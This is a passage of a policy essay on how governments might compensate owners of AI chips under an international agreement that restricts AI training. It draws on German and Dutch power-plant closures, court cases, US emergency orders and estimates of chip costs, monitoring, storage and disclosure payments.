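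In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who had bet against Nvidia's shares, argued that the chips' real useful life was closer to two or three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Falling rental prices lent some support to his argument. An H100 rented for as much as $8 an hour in 2023 but often for $2 to $3 by 2025. Amazon cut its H100 prices by about 44% in June 2025.

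CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, replied that same month that the company's A100s, a model from 2020, were fully booked, and that when an earlier contract for a batch of H100s ended, customers had taken them over at 95% of the original price. In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserving servers with H200s, a later version of the H100, by about 15%. Resale prices are harder to find because companies usually sell used servers privately.

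Both sides have money at stake, and their evidence is compatible. Rental prices fell sharply as supply caught up with demand and held up when chips were short. Knowing that an A100 is booked is not enough to tell how much of its original price it still earns.

The dispute matters for compensation because, with even depreciation, two years' notice leaves a third of a new chip's cost unrecovered if the chip lasts three years and two-thirds if it lasts six. For 5 million new H100s at $31,000 each, the unrecovered cost would be about $52 billion in the first case and $103 billion in the second. Scarcity also makes notice less effective. Lowering *k* in the formula from 40% to 10% would raise the share of a five-year chip's value left after two years from 36% to 54%. A government should therefore set the notice period using rental prices from shortly before the announcement rather than the chip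 lifetimes in companies' accounts.

### What owners could do before the deadline

Notice is an inexpensive way to compensate owners of short-lived assets like chips, but the owners would keep using the chips until the notice period ended, which the rule may be meant to prevent. In 120 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could deliver 288 million H100-hours, enough for about 1,000 training runs at the draft's limit of 10^24 operations or one run 1,000 times as large. Two years would allow more than 6,000 runs at that limit.

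The Netherlands could tolerate ten more years of coal because each year's emissions did limited additional harm, and the emissions stopped when the plants stopped burning coal. But a model trained during the notice period would still exist after its owner surrendered the chips, and anyone with a copy could run it elsewhere. A deadline would also give developers a reason to hurry. A company that had planned a large training run for the following year might start it immediately and put less effort into testing the result.

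Owners who only run existing models pose much less of a problem, since the MIRI draft would let people keep using those models. Giving these owners a long notice period would save the government money at little risk, provided inspectors could tell them apart from owners training new models.

### Monitoring now, surrender later

A government could avoid most of this danger by limiting training immediately and allowing more time only for moving or surrendering the chips. The timetable in the draft's Appendix D, which gives the smallest clusters up to two years, already partly does this.

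The laboratory's figures show what each kind of delay is worth. The middle column gives the laboratory's loss if the limits on use begin on that date and it keeps the chips. The last column gives the legal income it would lose by handing over the chips if the limits already applied.

| Date after the announcement | Loss from the limits on use | Further loss from surrender |
|---|---|---|
| At once | $1,300,000 | $500,000 |
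| 120 days | $1,086,000 | $418,000 |
| 1 year | $650,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 years | $217,000 | $83,000 |

Delaying the limits for two years would reduce the laboratory's loss by almost $1.1 million, but the laboratory could train whatever it liked in the meantime. Delaying only the surrender would reduce the loss by $417,000, but would be much safer because the laboratory would spend those two years on permitted work.

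This design would help large developers very little, because their loss comes almost entirely from the limits on use, which would start immediately. The Dutch restriction of 2022 suggests that an immediate limit on use is also the part of the policy most likely to require payment. A government could pay large developers for the first year or two, when the loss is greatest, and treat the remaining years as ordinary business risk.

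Monitoring everyone from the first day would also be difficult. Until inspectors arrived, the government could require owners to disconnect the fast links between servers. Large training runs need these links, but many existing models can run without them. Some owners would cheat, and small clusters would be hard to check, but a small cluster would need much longer to complete a dangerous run.

### Payments that fall with delay

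A government could instead keep the deadline and pay owners more the earlier they comply. The payment has to fall each month by more than the owner would gain from waiting that month. During the first year, each month without limits is worth about $54,000 to the laboratory, so it would wait if the payment fell by $30,000 a month but accept the limits at once if the payment fell by $60,000 a month.

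The gain from waiting drops to about $36,000 a month in the second year and $18,000 in the third, so the payment should fall fastest at first. A single schedule would not suit everyone, because some owners earn far more per chip than others. The government could address this by making the payment fall steeply, perhaps to zero within a year. That would be harsh on owners who are ready to hand over their chips when the secure sites are full. For them, the payment should stop falling on the day they offer the chips and let inspectors seal them.

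Payments that fall over time would not persuade a company to hand over its chips early if it expected one last training run to give it a decisive lead over its rivals. They are useful for getting small owners to do so, but they can't replace an immediate legal limit on large runs.

### Warnings before owners buy

Uniper lost mainly because ministers had warned investors before it built its plant. A government that may restrict AI chips later could start giving similar warnings now. These warnings would weaken later claims for compensation without permitting any additional training. In the United States, they would matter under the *Penn Central* test, which considers the owner's reasonable expectations.

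Much as the Dutch required new coal plants to be ready for carbon capture, a government could require new data centers to have space and connections for monitoring equipment. It could also announce that it might switch off any cluster that inspectors cannot verify. Chips wear out or become outdated so quickly that nearly all of those in use by 2032 would have been installed after a warning given in 2027. A warning about coal plants would take decades to cover the same share.

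The government itself would have to warn companies about future limits, and more than once. The Dutch judges relied on six years of letters, reports and answers to parliament, some of which Uniper had repeated in its own documents. A proposal from a research organisation, or a bill with little chance of passing, would carry much less weight. A court would also look at what else officials had said. If a government warned companies about future limits while urging them to build the largest clusters in the world, the companies could argue, as Uniper did, that the government had encouraged the investment, and they might have more success than Uniper.

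## Process, consent and whether closures last

The Dutch courts settled whether the state owed Uniper anything for the coal ban. They did not settle whether workers and taxpayers thought the ban was fair, or whether a later government would keep it. People use the word "legitimacy" for all of this, but it helps to ask three separate questions about a closure:

- Did the government follow a lawful procedure?
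- Do the people who lose from the closure, and the people who pay for it, accept it?
- Does the closure survive a change of government?

Whether a closure lasts can have little to do with how properly it was decided. Germany's shutdown of its oldest reactors in March 2011 was unlawful, yet none of them ran again. Michigan's Campbell coal plant is still open, even though regulators spent years examining its closure plan.

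### The moratorium of March 2011

Five days after the Fukushima accident began, Germany's environment ministry asked the states, which supervise reactors, to shut down the oldest ones for three months. The ministry relied on a clause in the Atomic Energy Act that lets regulators stop a plant they suspect is dangerous. On 18 March, Hesse ordered RWE to stop Biblis A at once and not to restart Biblis B, which was offline for maintenance.

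RWE sued on 1 April. By the time Hesse's highest administrative court ruled, in February 2013, the orders had long expired. The court found them unlawful on two independent grounds, according to the Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of a state parliamentary inquiry. Hesse's environment ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing. The orders were also wrong in substance, because the conditions in the act were not met, the ministry had not exercised its discretion properly, and the shutdown was disproportionate. In December 2013 the Federal Administrative Court refused to hear Hesse's appeal. The lack of a proper hearing was enough to decide the case, so the federal court never examined the other faults.

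The ministry's own specialists had raised legal concerns before the orders went out, and nobody made up for the missing hearing while the case was in court. Hesse's governing parties later said that most of the public and the state parliament had supported an immediate shutdown, which was probably true but was no defence.

Neither the federal government nor Hesse wanted to be responsible for the decision afterwards. The federal ministry had chosen the legal basis and drafted the text, and Hesse had copied most of it. Hesse's officials told the inquiry that they had only carried out a federal decision, and one described the federal government as the conductor throughout. The federal ministry called it a joint decision. Responsibility mattered because whoever had made the decision might have to pay for it.

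### Why nobody collected damages

In August 2014 RWE sued Hesse and the federal government for about €235 million, an amount that would have been hard to justify by the three-month order alone. Biblis B was due to stay offline until 22 May anyway, so it lost less than four weeks of operation to the order. At full power, the two reactors could have generated about 3.4 TWh in the lost time. The claim works out at about €70 per megawatt-hour, more than electricity was selling for in 2011, so it presumably also covered later weeks or other costs.

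No court decided what RWE was owed. In December 2016 the operators announced that they would drop their moratorium lawsuits and other lawsuits as part of the nuclear waste settlement (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Atomkraftbetreiber kündigen Klagerücknahmen an* (2016)). The dropped claims were worth between €600 million and €800 million, according to a *Spiegel* report summarised in Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear utilities waive claims / Scrap bonus for combustion engines?* The anti-nuclear group .ausgestrahlt called the offer a publicity exercise because the companies were still seeking €12 billion in other cases (DW's *Insincere offer from nuclear utilities?* (2016)).

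E.ON and EnBW had already lost similar claims. In July 2016, a court in Hannover rejected E.ON's demand for €382 million over Isar 1 and Unterweser (World Nuclear News, *Court rejects EOn's compensation claim*, 2016). The judge said E.ON could have challenged the orders immediately but had not. E.ON had argued that even with a challenge, its reactors would have been offline long enough to cause similar losses, DW reported.

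A court in Bonn had dismissed EnBW's claim for €261 million that April. The judges thought the order was probably unlawful, but under German law a lawsuit would have suspended it, so EnBW could have kept its reactors running and avoided the loss. They did not accept the company's fear of losing customers or damaging its image as an excuse for not suing (Lang and Lang 2016, *EnBW*). The same argument could have weakened the claim of RWE, which did sue but left Biblis A switched off.

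The rule gives owners a reason to object early, while the state can still correct its mistake. But it is harsh on a company that cooperates in a national emergency, and a government that wants companies to cooperate should not leave them financially worse off for doing so.

### The coal commission

Germany prepared its coal exit much more carefully. In June 2018 the government appointed a commission with 28 voting members from industry, trade unions, environmental groups, research institutes and the mining regions. Neither RWE nor LEAG had a seat, although associations representing energy companies did. Three members of parliament took part without a vote.

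In January 2019 the commission voted 27 to 1 to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. Hannelore Wodtke, who represented residents of Lusatia, cast the only vote against, objecting that the plan did not save a village threatened by mining. The environmental groups voted for the package but recorded their view that 2038 was too late.

Money made the agreement easier to reach. The commission recommended €40 billion over about 20 years for the mining regions, for projects such as railways, research institutes and relocated federal offices. That is about nine times what the government promised RWE and LEAG. With roughly 20,000 people working directly in lignite, it comes to about €2 million per job, though the money is meant for the whole regional economy, not the workers themselves. The commission also wanted to protect electricity customers from price rises.

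Parliament passed the regional aid in 2020 but departed from the commission's advice in other ways. The commission had asked the government to negotiate to keep the new Datteln 4 plant from opening, but it opened in May 2020. The commission had also wanted emissions to fall steadily, but the law left many of the lignite closures until the end of the 2020s. In January 2020 several former members, including Barbara Praetorius, one of the four chairs, accused the government of breaking the compromise. Secrecy about the payments to lignite operators added to the dispute.

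An agreement among organisations also does not bind people outside them. The government's deal to bring RWE's closures forward to 2030 let the company mine under the hamlet of Lützerath. In January 2023 police removed the protesters who had occupied it, while thousands more demonstrated nearby.

### Does taking part, or being paid, raise support?

The commission's vote shows that the organisations could accept the plan, but not that the public supported it. Rinscheid and Wüstenhagen (2019) gave German voters a series of choices between coal exits with different dates and consequences, and found that voters preferred to phase out coal earlier than 2038, the deadline Germany had chosen.

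The best evidence from regions that lose the jobs comes from Spain. In 2018 its Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close most of the remaining coal mines, with early retirement for older miners and about €250 million for the regions. In *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2024) found that the Socialists gained about two percentage points more at the next election in mining municipalities than in similar places without mines. The effect is small, but one might have expected the party to lose votes by closing the mines. The study cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the negotiations.

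No equally clean comparison exists for Germany's €40 billion. The far-right AfD, which opposes the coal exit, came first across Lusatia in the 2025 federal election, but it also came first in almost all of eastern Germany.

An experiment in Indonesia better isolated the effect of participation. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, studied 49 villages randomly assigned to choose development projects either at meetings of local representatives or by a vote of all residents. Residents who could vote were much more satisfied with the result, even though both methods led to broadly similar projects. However, these villagers were choosing a benefit, and people voting on a loss may react differently.

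Payment can reduce support. In 1993 Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents of central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, and 50.8% said yes. When the researchers added that parliament would compensate every resident, acceptance fell to 24.6%. Their paper, *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), argues that the offer weakened people's sense of civic duty.

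A cash offer seems more likely to offend a university laboratory than a cloud company. If a government asks the laboratory to give up its chips for everyone's safety, offering cash might make the request look like an ordinary purchase and invite haggling. A company that bought chips to make a profit has no similar reason to take offence.

### Germany's delays and reversals

Germany's last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022. After Russia cut gas supplies, parliament let them run until 15 April 2023. The extension was short partly because nobody had ordered new fuel. The decision remained controversial, and in July 2024 parliament set up a committee to investigate how ministers had made it. The committee reported in February 2025 (Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des 2. Untersuchungsausschusses der 20. Wahlperiode* (2025)).

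No German reactor has run since. Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in 2025, has called the nuclear exit a serious strategic mistake, but his government has not tried to restart the closed plants. Dismantling had made a restart very difficult by the time he took office.

Coal plants were easier to bring back. Those that returned in 2022 and 2023 ran under a temporary law that expired in March 2024, and many closed again that spring. In November 2025, under Chancellor Merz, parliament approved the new contract with LEAG, which kept the closing dates for the company's plants, running to 2038. The coal exit has continued through an energy crisis and two changes of chancellor, although most of its lignite closures are still to come.

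### Federal orders to keep American coal plants open

Consumers Energy, the utility that issued bonds for its Karn units, planned to close its J.H. Campbell plant on 31 May 2025. Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan after finding that the replacements would be reliable, cheaper and less polluting. Eight days before the planned closure, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay open (Greene 2026, *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power*). The department invoked section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, an emergency power previously used for short crises such as wartime blackouts and extreme weather. These orders last up to 90 days, but the department kept renewing them.

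In September 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit struck down the first order (*People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*, 2026). The judges held that the department may use its emergency power only when a risk of substantial harm requires immediate action by the department itself. States are responsible for long-term planning, and the department could not use an emergency power to choose the plants it preferred. The judges also warned that the department's reading of the law threatened the stability of the energy market (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

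The plant stayed open after the ruling because the order the court struck down had expired more than a year earlier and later orders had replaced it. On 13 November 2026 the department issued its seventh order (Walton 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). Environmental groups said they were considering further legal action.

Campbell was one of six plants that the Department of Energy ordered to delay retirement in 2025. Two of them generated no electricity in the first quarter of 2026, and by June another was offline for repairs, according to Howland (2026), in *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* The Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes coal, puts the cost of keeping such plants available at about $550 million a year. The department claims in *Energy Secretary Keeps Coal-Fired Generation Operational in the Midwest*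 (2026) that its emergency order reduces energy costs. There is some evidence that the plants have been useful, since Howland found that a few ran when electricity was scarce, but a plant that generates nothing for three months is an expensive source of backup power.

Electricity customers will probably pay most of this, and the department pays none of it. Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping Campbell open, or over $560,000 a day. In August 2025 FERC agreed to spread Campbell's costs over customers in the northern and central parts of the regional grid, well beyond Michigan. Proceedings over how much the company can recover were still pending when the court ruled. The ruling makes charging customers harder to justify, because they would be paying for an order the department had no power to give. Charging shareholders would be no fairer, since the company was obeying the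 order.

### Legally final and physically irreversible

A closure is legally final when nobody can challenge it in court any longer. It is physically irreversible when restarting the plant would be impossible, or would cost so much that nobody would try. Either can happen without the other, as when a plant is demolished while its closure is still being challenged in court.

| Plant | Legal position | Physical condition | What happened |
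|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis A | Courts found the shutdown order unlawful | Generator cut from the turbine by 2014 | Never restarted |
| Last three German reactors | Law required closure by the end of 2022 | Intact | Ran until April 2023 |
| German coal plants closed by auction | Owners had agreed to stop burning coal | Many intact | Some returned temporarily |
| Campbell | Regulators had approved closure in May 2025 | Intact | Still open under federal orders |

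In these cases, whether a closure lasted depended more on the plant's physical condition than on its legal position. The table shows where reversals are possible, but not that they are common, because it leaves out the many intact plants that closed on schedule and stayed closed. At Biblis, the state parliament voted unanimously for prompt dismantling in March 2012, almost a year before the court ruled against the shutdown (Hessische Landesregierung's *Rückbau des Atomkraftwerkes Biblis*). By the time of the ruling, RWE could at most win money, not reopen the plant.

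### Emergency orders for AI chips

A government might first restrict AI chips by emergency order, perhaps days after a serious accident. The German and American orders both lasted about three months and expired long before courts found them unlawful. An emergency order can therefore work for a while even if it is illegal, which makes such orders tempting and easy to abuse.

Some of Hesse's mistakes would be easy to avoid. Officials could give chip owners two days to respond in writing, or hear them immediately after acting if they couldn't wait that long. One authority should make the decision, give its own reasons and accept liability for it. This matters even more under an international agreement, because a national government could blame the coalition's technical body, and an owner might have no way to sue that body.

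The order should also specify what danger a particular kind of cluster poses. The judges in Bonn wanted evidence that the reactors in question might cause harm, and alarm about an accident abroad was not enough. The Constitutional Court was more lenient in 2016, but it was reviewing a law that parliament had passed, not an emergency order. A government that wants to act on a general view of the risk should therefore get a law through parliament before the order expires. Germany missed that deadline by seven weeks in 2011, and its officials argued about who was in charge in the meantime.

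Letting a lawsuit automatically suspend the order would be dangerous with chips, because the owner of 100,000 H100s could finish a training run at the draft's limit within hours of suing. The limits should stay in force during a lawsuit. But suing would then not prevent owners' losses, so the government could not fault them for failing to sue, as the courts faulted E.ON and EnBW. The government should promise to compensate owners if it loses in court. Three months of limits would cost the laboratory with 64 H100s about $160,000.

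Renewals need a limit too. A legislature could allow one 90-day order, with a court hearing before it expires, and require its own vote for any extension. Otherwise a government could replace each order before anyone can get a useful ruling on it, as the Department of Energy has done at Campbell.

### Who should be at the table

The owners of the largest data centers will make themselves heard whatever happens. A chip commission should also include universities with small clusters, businesses and hospitals that depend on AI services, workers at AI companies, and towns that host data centers and in some cases depend heavily on the tax revenue. It should include representatives of the general public as well, because the public would bear the risk from uncontrolled AI and might pay the compensation.

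The owners could give evidence without voting, as RWE and LEAG did. If they had a vote, the commission might turn into a negotiation over their payments. Regional aid could be far smaller than for coal, since data centers employ few people once they are built and, under the MIRI draft, the largest would stay where they are.

The coal commission took seven months, and parliament needed another year and a half to pass the law. A process that long would not fit into the draft's 120 days, so a government would have to hold the discussion before it signed an agreement. It should also promise to explain publicly why it departs from any of the resulting advice. The German government lost some of the goodwill it had gained from the commission's 27 to 1 vote because members felt that it kept only the parts of their advice it liked.

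### Storing chips or destroying them

Stored chips, like coal plants held in reserve, can be brought back into use. In the auction example, the government bought 40,000 H100-equivalents and kept them switched off. If a later government left the agreement, it could reconnect them and complete a training run at the draft's limit in seven hours. If the chips had been destroyed, that government would have to buy replacements, which would cost about $1.2 billion at 2025 prices and take much longer if the coalition had shut down production.

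Taking the stored chips back would normally become less useful each year as they became outdated. If chip production were capped, however, they could remain among the best in the world, and there would still be a strong temptation to take them back.

But storage protects owners against a government's mistakes. If a court finds that the government had no right to take the chips, it can order stored chips returned, but the owner of shredded chips can only ask for money. Storage also allows a sensible change of policy, for instance if researchers find a reliable way to make advanced AI safe.

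A government could destroy the chips that owners had sold voluntarily, because nobody would have a claim to get them back. It could store the chips that owners were disputing, and decide what to do with them once the courts had finished. During storage, inspectors from several countries could hold the keys jointly, or keep the parts that connect the chips in another country. The government could still break in, but the other countries would know.

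## Where the power-plant comparison misleads

Some differences between chips and power plants matter for only one method of payment. For example, an auction works only if bidders can lose. The most obvious difference that affects every method is cost. The world's AI chips cost more than a hundred times what Germany agreed to pay the owners of its nuclear and coal plants. However, unlike with closed plants, owners can keep earning money from monitored chips, which could cut the bill by more than half.

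### The size of the bill

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks who owns the world's AI chips. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the capacity sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times as much as a year earlier, so about 13 million were sold in 2025 alone. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At that pace, 2026 would add 33 million and bring the total to 53 million. Some of these chips have worn out or are waiting for a data center, so 50 million is a reasonable round figure for the end of 2026.

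The whole stock cost about $1 trillion, assuming an average of $20,000 per H100-equivalent. This average is below the H100's price of $31,000 because newer chips supply the same capacity for less. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that such facilities cost about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, and that roughly two-thirds of this is for computing hardware. That is about $22,000 of hardware per H100-equivalent. Chips bought in 2026 were probably cheaper still, so $20,000 is a fair average for the whole stock.

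Spending by the largest buyers implies a similar total. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also reports that this is nearly three times the 2024 level. Adding roughly $250 billion for 2024 and $425 billion for 2025 gives $1.4 trillion. Google spends about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking. If that share applied to all investment by the four companies, about $900 billion would go to this hardware over the three years. Some of the hardware is not for AI, but the estimate also leaves out AI chips bought by other companies.

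What a government would pay depends mostly on whether it buys the chips:

| What the government pays for | Assumptions | Worldwide cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring every chip where it stands | 0.5% to 2% of the hardware's price | $5 billion to $20 billion |
| Moving clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents | 2% to 5% of the stock, at $1,000 to $18,000 per chip | $1 billion to $45 billion |
| Buying every chip | From book value to original price plus empty buildings | $650 billion to $1.5 trillion |

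The percentages in the first two rows are guesses. The cost of moving varies widely because it depends on whether the secure sites have spare room. If they do, the government pays for transport, installation and lost working time. If not, somebody must build more space, at about $14 billion per gigawatt of server power. An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so a new place for it costs about $18,000. The low figure in the last row is based on chips losing their value evenly over three years. The high figure adds the buildings and power equipment that would sit unused, which cost nearly half as much as the hardware.

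Germany agreed to pay about €2.4 billion for its nuclear plants, up to €4.35 billion for lignite and just under €0.8 billion for hard coal. The total is about $8.7 billion at $1.15 to the euro. Paying $1 trillion for AI chips would cost about 115 times as much, and some ways of raising money look unrealistic at that scale. A levy of about 1% on cloud services could repay the bonds for 5 million H100-equivalents, but 50 million would require a levy of about 10%.

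Comparing costs per megawatt makes the gap look even larger, mostly because the figures measure different things. At 2025 prices, H100s cost about $45 million per megawatt of power they draw, over 200 times the cap in Germany's first coal auction. But the cap limited the compensation owners could request to stop burning coal at plants that were often old, while the $45 million is the price of new equipment. Comparing construction costs is fairer. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, or $38 million per megawatt. That is about 20 times as expensive as Uniper's MPP3 coal plant in Rotterdam, which cost about €1.5 million per megawatt.

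The cost is also less extraordinary for a large economy. About 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. Buying that share would cost around $720 billion, a little over 2% of a year's American output. Germany's payments to owners were about 0.2% of a year's output, but the €40 billion for its mining regions brings the total to about 1.1%. However, Germany is spreading that money over two decades, while an American government might have to find most of its money within a few years.

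### Chips that keep earning under monitoring

Since a monitored chip could still run existing AI models, the government would owe at most the value that the limits destroy:

Payment for lost use = value of the chips × (1 − share of value that survives)

For the laboratory with 64 H100s, $500,000 of the $1.8 million survived, or 28%. If every owner lost the same proportion, the loss on $1 trillion of chips would be $720 billion. But most chips do not belong to research laboratories. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power that year for research and training and the rest to serve users. If the other four did the same, the five developers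 used less than a quarter of the world's computing power for research and training.

The share of chips that keep their present use is not the same as the share of value that survives, because chips moved out of training would lower rental prices for all of them. Suppose a fraction *r* of the capacity has to move, and *e* measures how strongly demand responds to price, so that at *e* = 2 a small price cut of 1% raises use by about 2%. Every chip then earns this share of its old income:

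Surviving share = (1 − r)^(1/e)

The table applies the formula to $1 trillion of chips. The 40% column allows for smaller developers and for the leading ones buying computing power faster than everyone else.

| How demand responds to price | Loss if 25% of capacity has to move | Loss if 40% has to move |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly (e = 0.5) | $440 billion | $640 billion |
| In proportion (e = 1) | $250 billion | $400 billion |
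| Strongly (e = 2) | $130 billion | $230 billion |

Growing demand would reduce these losses. In the middle row, with 25% of capacity moving, demand for existing models would have to grow by a third to restore income to its old level. That seems possible if the coalition also caps production. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026 even though supply was growing quickly. But some of that demand came from customers who wanted newer and better models, which the agreement would prevent.

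A government that paid for monitored chips as if they had been shut down would therefore overpay by hundreds of billions of dollars. But losses would vary widely around the average, because some owners would have to switch off their clusters while others already rent out their chips only to run existing models.

### Profits that exceed the cost of the hardware

Hardware cost is a poor measure of what developers think they would lose. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent the Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. Even if the deal covers 600,000 H100-equivalents, the annual rent could reach $25,000 for each one, which is more than the estimated price of buying it, though the rent also covers the building and electricity. Anthropic presumably expects the models it runs and trains there to earn more than the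 rent.

In *AI's $1.5T Question*, the investor dcahn calculates how much revenue one year of AI investment must generate. He doubles Nvidia's expected yearly data center sales to include buildings and other equipment, then doubles the result so that cloud companies and AI developers together keep a 50% margin. This gives $1.5 trillion in sales to final customers over the equipment's life, half of which would be margin. The calculation doesn't predict what investors will earn, but it suggests that claims for lost profit could be as large as the entire investment.

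The power companies also asked for profits they had hoped to make, but the amount of electricity a plant can produce limits those profits. A developer could claim that its next model would have taken over much of the world's office work. Developers' claims can also add up to more than they could have earned together. If four companies each put their chance of winning a market worth $5 trillion in profits at 40%, their expected profits total $8 trillion.

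A government has good reasons to refuse most of this. German law does not protect hopes of future profit, and American law considers whether expectations were reasonable, which is hard to prove for a product that does not exist. If the feared danger is real, the companies would also have earned those profits by imposing it on everyone else. Recent financial accounts do little to support the claims. Over the year to September 2026, the four big spenders had about $62 billion left after their investments, 70% less than a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in during the last three months. Fitzgerald also reports that they plan to invest even more in 2027, an expense that an agreement might spare them.

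Even if the government refuses to pay for lost profits, it faces a problem that was rare with power plants, because OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, mostly as a customer of other companies. If the government compensated the chips' owners while Anthropic's contracts stayed in force, a cloud company could collect both rent and compensation, and Anthropic would pay for training capacity it could not use. A law would have to let such customers reduce or cancel their contracts, and the government would then compensate owners only for the income they lost as a result.

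### Paying owners to come forward

German regulators knew where every reactor was, so they did not have to pay owners to disclose them. With chips, disclosure may be the most valuable thing an owner can sell. Stewart (2026), in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers sent about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $31,000 each, that is roughly 97,000 H100s, which together could complete a training run at the draft's limit in about three hours.

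Sales records would help inspectors but would not give them a complete list of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China and assigns a significant minority of the world's capacity to "Other" owners. Chip makers usually record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles and sells servers.

The payment needed to persuade an owner to register its chips depends on how much it expects to gain by hiding them rather than on how much the limits would cost it. If the laboratory hides its 64 chips successfully, it keeps the $1.3 million that the limits would cost it. If inspectors find the chips at once, it loses that income and pays a fine of, say, $2 million. With a 30% chance of discovery, hiding is worth 0.7 × $1.3 million − 0.3 × $2 million, or $310,000. Any larger payment should persuade the laboratory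 to register, and once the chance of discovery passes 39%, no payment is needed. Better detection therefore reduces the need for compensation, although a government may still want to pay the laboratory's full loss out of fairness.

This kind of payment would be cheap. The $310,000 comes to about $4,800 per chip. If clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents hold 2% to 5% of the world's stock, paying all their owners at that rate would cost $5 billion to $12 billion. Most of the remaining capacity is hard to hide, because five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 and most of them publish audited accounts.

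Compensation works less well on the owners who matter most. A group that wants chips for a forbidden training run, or a government running a secret project, will not give them up for a few thousand dollars each. Paying ordinary owners would still help indirectly, because inspectors could then spend their time on undeclared clusters.

### New chips keep arriving

Because Germany had banned new coal plants, each closure brought the end of coal power closer. But buying chips while factories keep making them would achieve very little. If additions kept growing 2.5 times a year, buyers would receive about 83 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If a government coalition bought and destroyed the entire stock of 50 million at the end of 2026, manufacturers would replace that capacity in less than nine months. Even if production stopped growing, replacing it would take little more than a year.

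The growth comes from several chip designers. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the processors it produces for Google in one quarter of 2026. Their combined computing capacity equaled that of 2 million H100s, twice what Broadcom had shipped the quarter before.

Delay also raises the price of compensating chip owners, whereas it often lowers the price of closing a coal plant, which is usually worth less each year. A single chip loses value even faster, but the world's stock of chips keeps getting larger and newer. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest buyers will probably invest $1 trillion in 2027. If 65% of that goes to servers and networking, a one-year delay would add around $650 billion of hardware that a government might have to pay for.

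Orders for future equipment create another cost. At the end of September 2026, Google alone had committed to $924 billion of purchases over several years and had another $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations. These commitments cover energy and other supplies as well as chips, but they are about as large as the original cost of every AI chip in the world. If the coalition capped production, either Google would pay for equipment it could not have, or its suppliers would lose the sales. A scheme that compensated owners only for chips already delivered would leave Google and its suppliers to fight over these contracts in court.

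The coalition does have an advantage that coal regulators lacked, because only a handful of companies can make advanced chips and inspectors could monitor production at a few factories. Scher and colleagues rely on this monitoring to keep new chips from falling outside the agreement. But the limits on production have to begin before the government buys old chips, or at the latest on the same day, because owners could otherwise spend the compensation on better ones.

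### Customers without a substitute

When Germany closed a reactor, other plants supplied the same kind of electricity, and most customers noticed at most a change in price. An effective agreement on AI chips, by contrast, would leave nobody able to buy a more capable model anywhere. A company that hoped to design drugs with such a model would lose out even if it owned no chips. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up beneficial AI capabilities. Compensating chip owners does nothing for these would-be users, whose losses could be much larger than the cost of the hardware.

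The lack of a substitute could also make the agreement end sooner. Germany brought coal plants back within months when gas ran short, even though it could import electricity and use less. A government in an epidemic or a war might face far more pressure to reopen its training clusters if it believed that only a new model could help.

However, existing models could become much cheaper to use. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Meta expects to make Muse, its personal agent, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. The same chips could then provide AI's current abilities to many more people. How far this would go under the agreement is uncertain, because the draft restricts research on AI algorithms, and a method that makes a model cheaper to run may also make a more capable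 one easier to train.

### Governments that have to move together

Germany got most of the safety it paid for by closing its reactors, even though France kept its own running. Acting alone would not work for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, another country might catch up within a couple of years. Compensation paid by one government would therefore buy only a short delay unless its rivals stopped too.

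The cost would fall unevenly. China has received about 10% of the world's computing capacity since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If every government bought the chips on its own territory, the United States would pay about seven times as much as China. American negotiators might ask other countries to contribute, since everybody would benefit. China could reply that the United States was giving up a lead it would not have kept for long. This dispute could easily take longer than the few months available, given that Germany needed ten years to settle with four companies under its own laws.

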